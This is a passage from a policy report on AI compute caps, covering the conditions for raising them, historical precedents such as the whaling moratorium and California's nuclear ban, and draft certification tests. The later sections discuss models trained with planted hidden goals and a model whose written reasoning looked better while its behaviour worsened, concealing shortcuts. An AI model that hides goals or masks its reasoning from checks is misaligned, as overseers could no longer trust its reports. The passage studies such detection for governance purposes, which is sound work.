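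Finke's agreement lapses unless the parties approve conditions or an extension, so a government that dislikes the cap can end it by refusing every proposal. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, shows how a fixed term can fail. Two days before it was due to expire, the two countries extended it by five years. Russia then suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired.

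The third option is to send the question to a wider vote, as the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website does when its council cannot reach consensus. A vote breaks the deadlock, but it can leave one of the leading AI powers on the losing side. That country would have a strong reason to withdraw, and an agreement without it might not last.

For a disputed milestone, keeping the cap is the best of these defaults. Governments can raise an overly strict cap the next year, but if they raise it too soon, they may be unable to delete every copy of a dangerous model. To stop one government from blocking an increase indefinitely, the agreement could require a new vote every year and a public explanation for each refusal. It could also set a date, perhaps ten years away, when the parties would have to reconsider the whole agreement.

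Governments can still leave an agreement, whatever its default. Many treaties allow a country to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the country itself decides whether they have. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that the treaty prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise the withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed one country to end the agreement for everyone by giving notice, a rule that an AI agreement should avoid.

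Omitting the withdrawal clause would make leaving harder but not impossible. Under the general law of treaties, the parties can end an agreement if they all consent. A country may also be able to leave if an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks such changes are hard to predict, but says one likely example is an outside country gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A treaty that explicitly covered that situation would be safer than one that left members to argue during a race about whether they could leave.

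### Whether any body could take the role now

No existing body has a mandate to set the milestone, certify it and decide what happens by default, and the United States opposes creating one. President Trump told the UN on 22 September 2026 that the country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He also said that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there.

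The Security Council discussed AI the next day. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the meeting that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global governance structure. That position rules out both a new certifying body and the cap itself for now. The United States had already objected to the UN's scientific panel. Inquirer quotes an American representative who refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the panel's members were not selected transparently. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the members came from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three UN bodies.

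China's position was less clear. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, warned against "digital hegemony" and recommended open-source models. Fu's warning about countries forming cliques suggests that China would resist a certifying body run by the United States and its allies. China might accept one in which it had an equal say, but Fu made no such offer in those remarks.

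Other governments wanted more. France, which had called the meeting, compared AI to atomic energy and said that the international community must regulate it. Britain promised to put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) adds that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to license AI companies and halt the most dangerous work, including AI that improves itself. Each country could do that without agreeing with others on a milestone or on who would certify it.

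The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, told the Security Council that companies should not make these decisions alone. Altman asked for international standards and quick reporting of incidents, and Amodei wanted common standards for testing models. Neither request would make raising the cap depend on progress in alignment science, although common tests would make it easier to define a milestone later.

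Six days after the meeting, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the work and receive the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

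The auditors would examine whether one company's controls worked, not whether the whole field had learned to align AI. They would report to that company's board, and the accord gives no outsider the authority to stop a training run. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord allows that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Those meetings could produce useful drafts of a milestone, but the companies could not credibly judge whether it had been met, since each would benefit from a higher cap.

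The scientific work could begin without American approval of a new institution. Researchers could run the survey Finke proposes, and national institutes could start by trying to reproduce one another's tests for planted goals. Britain could put a draft milestone on the G20's agenda, where both the United States and China would see it. Both countries would still have to agree to impose a cap, and to raise it later.

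## Earlier bans and pauses that depended on scientific progress

Governments have little experience of agreeing on a limit and raising it later because science has advanced. Finke surveyed nine arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none gives specific criteria for ending its limits once they have served their purpose. Most cover only what happens if a country wants to leave before then.

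Three treaties have withdrawal rules that do not depend on whether the danger they address has passed. The Biological Weapons Convention binds its 189 parties indefinitely, but any of them can withdraw with three months' notice, though none has. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a country that is fighting a war stays bound until the war ends, even if it has already given notice. Countries could not leave the Paris Agreement during its first three years, and the United States has since given notice twice.

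That is partly because governments that banned biological weapons did not expect research to make them acceptable, so they had no reason to set conditions for lifting the ban. Many supporters of a compute cap, however, want more capable AI eventually. The ozone treaties are the closest precedent, because the parties to the Montreal Protocol review its limits at least every four years using new scientific assessments, but they have mostly used those reviews to tighten the limits. Finke rates the precedent for relaxing a limit because of progress in safety as low, but also considers precedent the least important of the four qualities that a condition should have.

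Four other limits, all outside Finke's survey, did depend on knowledge in some way.

| Limit | In force | What had to happen before it changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | Since the 1985/86 season | A scientific assessment, then a vote on new catch limits | Member governments, by a three-quarters majority |
| New nuclear plants in California | Since 1976 | A demonstrated, federally approved means of disposing of high-level waste | The state's Energy Commission, unless the legislature objected |
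| Underground nuclear tests, under an American proposal of 1960 | Never | Better detection of small explosions, which would have widened the ban | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union |
| American funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 to December 2017 | A new government policy on such research | The United States government |

### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, voted 25 to 7 to cut all commercial catch limits to zero. The California Coastal Commission (2010) quotes the clause, under which the limit "will be kept under review, based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, the IWC would assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision". The IWC promised only to consider other catch limits, so it could do so in good faith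 and still keep them at zero.

The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two reasons for the vote to pause commercial whaling. Scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers to apply the old system for setting catches, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Research could reduce the uncertainty about whale numbers but could not settle whether whaling was acceptable.

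The Commission's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years on that problem and was still working on it when the 1990 deadline passed. It developed the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that calculates safe catches from past catches and estimates of current whale numbers. The formula allows smaller catches when those estimates are uncertain. If a stock seems to be below 54% of its natural size, the permitted catch is zero. The scientists tested the formula on simulated whale populations, including some for which the catch records were badly wrong.

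Philip Hammond, who chaired the committee, resigned in 1993 because governments still had not adopted its work. They accepted the formula a year later. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) declares that the formula "completes the main scientific component" of a system for managing commercial whaling. The resolution also forbids using the formula until the rest of the system is in place, and confirms that the ban continues.

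Some of this delay was justified, because the Commission had just learned that the Soviet Union had seriously under-reported its catches, including those of blue, humpback and right whales. Even an excellent formula for setting catch limits is of little use if whalers exceed them. In the resolution, the Commission therefore asked for an effective system of inspectors and observers (compliance verification, as this report uses the term) and for arrangements to keep total catches within the limits.

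Over the next decade, the list of unresolved issues grew as governments argued about satellite tracking of ships, registers of whale DNA, animal welfare and who would pay. In 2004 the Commission's chair proposed a package that would limit resumed whaling to national waters for an initial period of perhaps five years. Some governments objected to any link between finishing the inspection system and lifting the ban. Governments that opposed whaling on principle had little reason to help finish the system, because finishing it would bring whaling closer.

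In 2005 Japan forced a vote on a text that would have lifted the ban. It got 23 votes in favour and 29 against, with five abstentions. It needed three-quarters of the votes cast, or 39. This rule favoured whatever was already in force. The 29 opponents made up 56% of the votes cast, so they would have been too few to introduce the ban if it had not existed. By 2006 the International Whaling Commission considered its talks on the inspection system to be at an impasse.

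The ban on commercial whaling has now lasted about 40 years. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that Antigua and Barbuda and several other countries submitted a resolution to reconsider the ban, but that it was dropped on the last day of the Commission's meeting. Some countries had already resumed commercial whaling without waiting for the Commission to lift the ban. Norway, which had formally objected to the ban, did so in 1993, and Japan did so in 2019 after leaving the Commission.

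The whaling ban stayed in place for political reasons, even though scientists finished most of the work governments had asked of them. The same could happen with a compute cap. Some of its supporters worry about unemployment, concentrated power or superintelligence itself, and a breakthrough in alignment would not resolve those objections. Scher and colleagues' draft would make the cap even harder to lift than the whaling ban, since a single government could block an increase.

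The whaling ban is a weaker comparison when it comes to pressure to lift the limit. Few countries earn much from whaling, so keeping the ban costs most members almost nothing. A compute cap would restrict some of the world's richest companies and the governments that depend on them. The whale scientists also had an easier technical problem, because they could test their formula on thousands of simulated oceans before anyone used it to set a catch limit, whereas nobody knows how to simulate a superintelligence well enough to test an alignment method on it.

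### California's condition on nuclear waste

California has the closest precedent for a field-wide milestone. In 1976 its legislature barred new nuclear plants until the state's Energy Commission finds that there is a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" and that the federal government has approved it. The condition applies to every company, and a utility cannot avoid it by showing that its own reactor is safe. Like most proposed compute caps, the law did not restrict existing facilities.

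*Section 25524.2* (2019) of the California Public Resources Code defines disposal as a permanent and final method, though engineers may still be able to retrieve the waste. No disposal site has to be open when the Energy Commission makes its finding. A successful repository in another country would not be enough by itself, because an American agency has to approve the technology.

Under the law, once the Energy Commission makes the finding, it reports to the legislature and may approve new plants after 100 legislative days, unless either house votes to reject the finding and gives its reasons. If a house does so, the commission must review the evidence again. If it reaches the same conclusion, it may approve new plants after another 100 days unless both houses overrule it by statute. Experts judge the technology first, politicians can object, and the ban lifts by default if they don't. A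 compute agreement could copy this procedure almost unchanged.

California's 1976 law also included the second step of the two-step design. A separate section required the Energy Commission to check that each proposed plant would have enough room to store its spent fuel until permanent disposal was possible. A new plant therefore needed both a general advance in waste disposal and individual approval.

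The legislature asked for an early verdict, and in January 1978 the Energy Commission reported that it could not make the finding. Several utilities asked it to reconsider. The commission refused, in an order attached to Ryan (1978), *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition Relating to Nuclear Reprocessing*, a report to federal regulators. The commission called its verdict advisory and promised to keep reviewing the evidence. It expected significant developments soon, including federal standards due in 1978 and 1979 and an experimental disposal site planned for the 1980s. Almost 50 years later, it still has not made the finding.

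#### The Supreme Court ruling

The utilities also went to court, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power in this way. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Federal law gives the federal government complete control over nuclear safety but leaves economic questions, such as whether a new power plant is worth building, to the states. The court accepted California's explanation that the ban's purpose was economic. Without permanent disposal, storage pools could fill up and force reactors to close, which would make nuclear power an unreliable investment.

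California's ban survived because the court accepted that it was not about radiation. The federal regulator also knew at the time that nobody had solved the waste problem, but it kept licensing reactors. The two governments had the same scientific evidence and disagreed about whether to build reactors in the meantime, a question that evidence about disposal could not settle.

#### Fifty years without a finding

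*AB 2647* (2026), an analysis of a nuclear power bill by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, confirms that the Energy Commission has never made the required finding. The federal government was supposed to start taking spent fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a repository, but the committee says the programme has suffered from technical problems, lawsuits, poor management, rising costs and licensing delays. The ban has lasted so long partly because geologists and engineers still had work to do, and partly because politicians still had to find a place for the waste.

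Pressure to change the law has come instead from the state's climate goals and AI's growing demand for electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). A bill introduced in February 2026 would have let California approve reactor designs that federal regulators had licensed since 2005. By May, legislators had reduced it to a study, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). The bill became law on 30 September but left the ban in force. CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the deadline for the study.

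Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that California's lawmakers now worry much less about storing spent fuel than about getting all the state's electricity from clean sources by 2045. New Jersey has already acted on similar concerns, ending its moratorium by changing a condition that no one had met. Its 1973 law allowed a new plant only if its waste plan met federal disposal standards, which the governor's office called "an outdated standard that cannot be met", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*. The state can now approve a plant if it stores its waste safely.

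The same could happen to a compute cap. If alignment researchers made no progress for ten years while the economic value of AI kept growing, governments might replace a demanding milestone with an easier one and call the change modernisation. The change might be right if the old milestone was badly chosen, but governments would be raising the cap because they wanted more AI.

California could also wait more easily than a country in an AI race, because it can buy electricity from its neighbours and a reactor in Arizona gives Arizona no power over California. If one country kept a compute cap and its rival did not, the rival might gain a decisive military advantage. The missing knowledge is also different, since in 1976 people knew how to run a nuclear reactor and had yet to settle what to do with its waste, whereas nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.

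### The 1960 test-ban threshold

American negotiators once offered a nuclear test ban that would have become stricter as science advanced. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating in 1958, a conference of experts had just concluded that fewer than 200 monitoring stations could detect quite small explosions. Data from American underground tests soon showed that telling an explosion from an earthquake was harder than the experts had thought. American researchers also calculated that a country could make a bomb's signal perhaps 300 times weaker by setting it off in a huge underground cavity.

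On 11 February 1960, President Eisenhower responded by proposing to ban only the tests that inspectors could monitor. The ban would cover tests in the atmosphere, in the oceans, and in space as far as instruments could reach. It would also cover underground explosions with a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more, which American officials equated with about 20 kilotons of TNT, slightly more than the Hiroshima bomb. The three countries would do joint research on detection and extend the ban to smaller explosions as it improved. Eisenhower did not specify how good detection had to become, so the three governments would have had to agree on each extension.

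In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, provided that nobody conducted smaller tests during the research. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed in principle to a voluntary moratorium on those tests. The three governments had not settled how long it would last, or how many inspections to allow, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. The summit that might have completed the deal collapsed two weeks later. All three countries had observed an informal halt to testing since late 1958, but it ended when the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961.

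The threshold therefore never took effect, and governments set later limits for political reasons. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on an underground threshold of 150 kilotons, more than seven times the figure in Eisenhower's offer, even though seismologists could by then detect much smaller explosions. A 1996 treaty would ban tests of every size, but it has never entered into force.

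Eisenhower's threshold had the same weakness as a compute cap. Officials wanted to limit the power of bombs, but they set the limit on ground motion because instruments could measure it from a distance. A country could stay under the limit with a more powerful bomb by testing it in soft rock or a cavity, much as algorithmic progress lets a developer train a more capable model under the same compute cap. In both cases, the people who know most about how to evade the limit work for the governments and companies it is supposed to restrain.

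However, better seismographs would have shown whether countries were keeping their promises without making nuclear weapons safer, whereas alignment research is meant to make AI itself safer. The proposal is therefore a useful precedent for adjusting a compute cap as compliance verification improves, but a poor one for raising the cap when researchers learn to align AI. It also carried less risk if the scientists were wrong. If they had overestimated their ability to detect tests, a country might have cheated on a few small ones, but a mistaken alignment milestone could allow the training of a system that nobody can control.

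### The pause on gain-of-function research

In 2011 news broke that two research teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists call this gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Such research might help scientists recognise dangerous strains before an outbreak, but an altered virus could also escape and start a pandemic. Several accidents at American government laboratories in 2014, including one that may have exposed staff to live anthrax, made the risk of an escape harder to dismiss.

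On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would stop giving new funding to certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make these viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through the air. It would last until the government had completed a broad review and adopted a new policy on such research. Officials asked scientists who already had funding to pause this work voluntarily.

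The government could end the pause by adopting a policy, without any scientific discovery. Nobody had to show that laboratories had become safer, or that virologists could predict which mutations would make a virus spread. The pause did include serious scientific work, such as a risk and benefit assessment of more than 1,000 pages, which a federal advisory board used when it recommended extra review for a small group of the most dangerous experiments. But officials could have adopted a policy and ended the pause after almost any conclusion the assessment reached.

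They did so in stages. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance that allowed a department to resume funding once it had a suitable review process. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted one on 19 December 2017, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause the same day, after three years and two months. The new framework was a form of case-by-case licensing. Before the department funded any of the riskiest proposals, a panel would assess whether the laboratory could do the work safely and whether a less dangerous method could answer the same question.

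Scientists influenced the content of the policy, but officials decided when the pause ended. Of the four limits, only this one ended roughly as planned, and its condition was the easiest for the government to meet by itself. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would work much the same way. Such a condition makes an endless pause less likely, but only because the government can end the pause before anyone knows how to make the work safe.

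The pause was also much smaller in scale than a compute cap would be. The government could enforce it by stopping its own grants to a fairly small number of projects, so it needed no inspectors or foreign agreement. Researchers with private or foreign money could legally continue. A compute cap would have to bind companies that pay for their own training runs and governments that might prefer to hide theirs.

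The argument continued after the framework was adopted. Many scientists complained that its definitions were too narrow, and the department sent only a handful of projects through the full review in the first few years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to again suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written another policy.

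## Vague conditions and how far drafting can fix them

California's legislature wrote a fairly precise condition for lifting its nuclear ban, and the ban has still lasted 50 years. Most proposed conditions for lifting limits on AI are much vaguer, and critics object that nobody could apply them. People who wanted to keep a compute cap could always deny that researchers had done enough, which would make a temporary cap permanent. A government that wanted a higher cap could also declare success whenever it liked, and nobody could prove it wrong.

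### What "consensus" and "better ideas" would mean in practice

The Statement on Superintelligence had more than 50,000 signatories in 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety. They want a prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. But the signatories quoted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) disagree about what this requires. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal isn't a ban in the usual sense and simply asks for "adequate safety measures". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone misuses them. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence is by definition a power that people could neither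 understand nor control, and if he is right, no amount of research could satisfy the condition.

Governments could exploit this wording to argue for either keeping the cap or raising it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Without misquoting the survey, a government that wanted to keep the cap could point out that more than a third of experts saw a serious danger of catastrophe, and one that wanted to raise it could reply that the other 62% put the risk below 10% and call that a broad consensus.

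A reader of Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* complained that no technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met such criteria, so the ban would last more or less forever. Modern airliners are a counterexample, since nearly all engineers would agree that they are safe. But engineers came to agree after watching airliners fly for decades, and a ban on superintelligence rules out that kind of experience.

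The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a temporary pause may be necessary until people have "much better ideas about regulation and alignment". That wording would make it easier to declare success too early, because researchers publish new ideas about alignment all the time and a president could end the pause at any time by citing one of them. Marcus was writing a blog post, not a law, but the post criticises the Sanders and Casar bill partly because authoritarians could "play games with the rules", and his own condition would make that easier. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), hopes that companies will voluntarily slow down "until shared safety bars are established", a condition they could meet by agreeing on a very low bar.

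Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build more powerful systems only if they "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight are sufficient. This at least makes an authority responsible for deciding, but "high", "capable" and "sufficient" are no easier to define than "broad". Aguirre's proposal is also a form of case-by-case licensing.

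Some defenders of the Statement accept that it is vague and think it should be. In an exchange Mowshowitz describes, the AI policy writer Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign". The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first say they care about a problem and then make specific plans. Max Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which people rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's example is a good defence of a petition, but a treaty needs defined terms, just as laws against child labour eventually had to specify an age.

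Ball would have stayed silent if the Statement had said nobody should ever build superintelligence. But the condition worried Ball, who read it as "until proven safe" and couldn't see how existing research would continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed, was surprised, and imagined that the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball. The Statement asks for consensus rather than proof. Mowshowitz, another signatory, doubts anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, which the Statement doesn't define either.

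### Finke's four tests

Finke offers a more systematic way to judge a condition, using four tests:

- **Accuracy:** the condition tracks the real danger, even when somebody is trying to game it.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell when researchers have met the condition, and all the parties trust the evidence.
- **Sovereignty:** each government keeps a plausible way out in case its view of AI changes. A government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat.
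- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements, which gives governments more confidence in this one.

Finke grades seven approaches against these tests. "Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI.

| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
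| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Nothing in the table gets a high grade for both accuracy and verifiability. Finke thinks the two generally trade off, because it is hard to establish beyond dispute that research has advanced or that society has become more resilient. But a condition can also do badly on both, as the right to withdraw after extraordinary events does, since a country can decide for itself which events are extraordinary.

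Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Weighting the tests in this order can change which condition comes first. In a rough scoring where low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 3, a fixed time limit comes first with 9 points if all four tests count equally, and progress in preparedness gets 8. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times, verifiability twice and precedent once, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points and the time limit gets 19.

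This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would give more weight to the other three tests, and might well settle for a date. Finke also assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and thinks a larger lead would allow trading some verifiability and precedent for more accuracy.

The grades are rough. For an agreement with no relaxation condition, Finke rates precedent as medium in the table but low in the text. Finke also gives "progress in preparedness" a single grade of "medium", although it covers very different conditions. An expert council's forecast of human extinction would be much harder to verify than a mathematical proof.

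### How people could game a precise condition

A precise condition is easier to verify, but it also shows companies exactly what to produce. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. This happened by accident in Google's small training run, where the model's written reasoning looked better while its behaviour got worse. A company with a lot of money at stake would deliberately look for such a gap between the measure and the model's behaviour.

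Gaming a test may also be profitable when real research isn't. In the earlier example, no developer would spend $3 billion on research to gain $1 billion from a higher cap. But a developer that could learn to pass the test for $100 million, without solving the underlying problem, would net $900 million.

The AI Futures Project suggests that any measure of capability should include private benchmarks, which are harder to game because companies can't prepare for them. A certifying body could likewise keep its test models secret until the test began, but it would then have to prepare new ones for each attempt.

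The same group thinks expert judgments of how much risk a company is creating would fit the real goal better than measurable rules, but a hostile government could use those judgments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessor was biased. A limit on compute applies to every leading company equally, and an official who ignores a violation is easier to catch.

Vague conditions have the same weakness as expert judgments, because companies could lobby the officials who interpret the wording instead of preparing for a test. Outsiders would find this lobbying harder to detect than a rigged experiment, which other researchers can at least try to repeat.

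### Leaving the condition until later

Some people defend vague conditions because they think anything more specific would be false precision. In the online exchange over MIRI's exit plan, the defender who wanted to wait for credible safety cases added that Plan A had no better exit plan. A supporter of Plan A replied that people can already make some useful guesses about which safety cases would work.

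This supporter would accept a safety case based on security measures like Plan A's, even if the AI had bad goals. Many who favour a complete halt would not, because they expect any AI that can do the hardest alignment research to be too dangerous already. Both sides could therefore sign an agreement that required a "credible safety case" and discover years later that they had meant different things. Even an imperfect definition would expose the disagreement before they signed.

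The supporter of Plan A also complained that MIRI's agreement would substantially slow down practical safety research, and counted this as part of not having a good exit plan. No definition of success could fix this slowdown. Another participant thought the governing body could deal with problems as they arose. If government researchers needed more compute for an experiment, and independent experts confirmed this, the body could commission a data centre for them. But the researchers would have to rely on the body's goodwill.

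Critics disagree about whether Plan A settles too much or too little. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the plan's supporters quote Krier's objection that it "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error, and reply that the opposite is true. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for settling too little, and argues that a real agreement should narrow what governments can bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure is meant to do.

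Its author makes a comparison with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar stations can detect a missile launch. Deterrence would be much weaker if the only warning came from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. A condition based on undefined consensus would similarly leave rival governments without a signal that both could see and trust.

A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen well. The critic suspects instead that the gap exists because any procedure acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. If so, waiting for better science will not make the procedure easier to write.

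Finke proposes that governments impose the cap first and write the conditions while it is in force. This is a good answer to the objection about false precision. It also explains the two missing grades in the table, since nobody can judge the accuracy or verifiability of a condition that hasn't been written. But governments would have to accept a cap without knowing what would lift it, and anyone who benefited from the cap could stall the drafting, much as opponents of whaling stalled the inspection system.

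Governments could avoid some of this by postponing only the technical parts. They can't know today which method will detect hidden goals, but they can already agree on how often a method may fail, who should run the test and how many votes certification needs. None of those decisions depends on a scientific discovery, and they are the ones governments would be most tempted to change once they knew whose companies stood to gain.

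### Combining tests that work differently

Several different kinds of test are harder to game than one, because a trick that works on one may not help with another. For example, a company that trained its model to stop mentioning shortcuts would do better on a simple check of the model's written reasoning, but worse on a test that compared the reasoning with what the model had done.

Suppose a method that works has a 90% chance of passing each of three tests, a method that doesn't work has a 10% chance, and the results are independent.

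| Rule | Chance that a bad method passes | Chance that a good method passes |
|---|---|---|
| A single test | 10% | 90% |
| Any two of three tests | 2.8% | 97% |
| All three tests | 0.1% | 73% |

Requiring a method to pass two of the three tests lets through fewer bad methods than a single test and rejects fewer good ones. Requiring all three gives the best protection against a bad method but rejects more than a quarter of the good ones, and a long enough list of required tests could make the cap permanent even if none of the wording were vague. But under a two-of-three rule, a company could ignore whichever test it found hardest. Governments could make the most important test compulsory and let companies choose between the other two.

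Whether a company meets a risk limit can also depend on how a body combines expert estimates. The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average from several outside assessors. If four assessors put a company's risk of causing a catastrophe at 1.2% a month and a fifth, under pressure from the company, put it at zero, a simple average would be 0.96%, just under a limit of 1%. The median would still be 1.2%, so a single compromised assessor could distort the result much less.

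### Redrafting "broad scientific consensus"

A survey could replace the word "consensus", provided that the agreement defined who takes part, what they have to answer and how many have to agree. For a cap that would rise to 10^25 FLOP, the clause might read:

> The parties shall hold two surveys, at least one year apart, of (a) everyone who published three or more papers at the machine learning conferences in Annex A in the previous five years, and (b) everyone who published three or more papers on alignment at the venues in Annex B during the same period. Both surveys shall ask: "If developers train models with up to 10^25 FLOP under the safeguards in Annex C, what is the probability that any of these models will escape human control and kill more than a million people within ten years?" Scientific consensus exists if, in both surveys, at least 70% of each group respond and at least 80%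 of the respondents in each group answer "less than 1%".

Counting the two groups separately prevents a large majority of machine learning researchers from outvoting the alignment specialists. The question is about the next cap rather than superintelligence, so researchers only have to judge models somewhat larger than those they have studied. Raising the cap in steps also partly answers Ball's worry, since research could continue on the models each new cap allowed.

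The minimum response rate matters as much as the pass mark. If 80% of respondents agree but only 30% of the group respond, just 24% of the group have endorsed the higher cap. A 70% minimum would raise that to at least 56%. Organisers should also invite everyone, because a random sample can give the wrong result. If 78% of a large group would answer "less than 1%", a sample of 400 would show 80% or more about one time in six.

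This wording would have prevented the dispute over the 2023 survey. Even under a much easier rule, requiring 80% of researchers to put the risk below 10%, the answers would have fallen 18 percentage points short. The survey question was different, but no government could have called that result a pass.

A survey still measures opinion, and the experts could all be wrong for the same reason. Many of them work for companies that would profit from a higher cap, and answering anonymously would protect them from their employers but not remove their financial interest. Opponents of a higher cap could also organise a boycott. In a group of 300 alignment specialists, 91 could keep the cap in place by refusing to answer, whatever the other 209 thought. Companies could help sympathetic employees publish enough papers to qualify, so an independent committee would have to keep the lists of venues up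 to date.

The clause also leaves out the Statement's demand for strong public support. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the Statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This result doesn't show whether the same people would want superintelligence once scientists agreed, or what people in other countries want.

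### Redrafting "can detect hidden goals"

A requirement that researchers "can detect hidden goals" is easier to turn into a test, using the planted goals described earlier. A first draft might read:

> Two institutes from rival countries shall together train at least 300 models to pursue a hidden goal, using a different kind of goal for each. They shall give at least 300 other models the same amount of harmless extra training. Investigators who do not know which models have hidden goals shall apply a published method to all the models. The method passes if it flags every model with a hidden goal and no more than 5% of the others.

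Ordinary models get the extra training so that investigators can't pass by detecting signs of recent retraining instead of hidden goals. Even a 5% false alarm rate would be a nuisance for licensing. If eight safe developers applied for approval, the method would have a 34% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of their models.

The number 300 comes from a short calculation. If a method misses a proportion *m* of hidden goals, and the trials are independent, its chance of finding all 300 is

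(1 − *m*)^300.

A method that misses 1% of goals has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of finding all 300, and a worse method has a smaller chance. If investigators find all 300, governments can say with 95% confidence that the method misses less than about 1% of goals like these. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts this upper limit at 3 divided by the number of trials.

A rule that allows no misses will often reject an excellent method. If the institutes prepared more models, they could allow a miss or two and keep the same level of confidence.

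| Models with hidden goals | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the method misses 1% | Chance of passing if it misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 4.9% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5.0% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5.0% | 97% |

The second version seems the best compromise. It needs about 60% more models with hidden goals, but it cuts the chance of rejecting a method with a 0.1% miss rate from 26% to 8%.

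The calculation also depends on the 300 trials being independent. Suppose the institutes planted only ten kinds of goal, with 30 nearly identical models for each, and the method either found a kind every time or never did. The 300 results would then provide only as much evidence as ten independent trials. Finding all ten kinds would show with 95% confidence only that the method missed less than about 26% of kinds. The draft therefore requires a different kind of goal for each model, although researchers may struggle to think of 300 distinct kinds.

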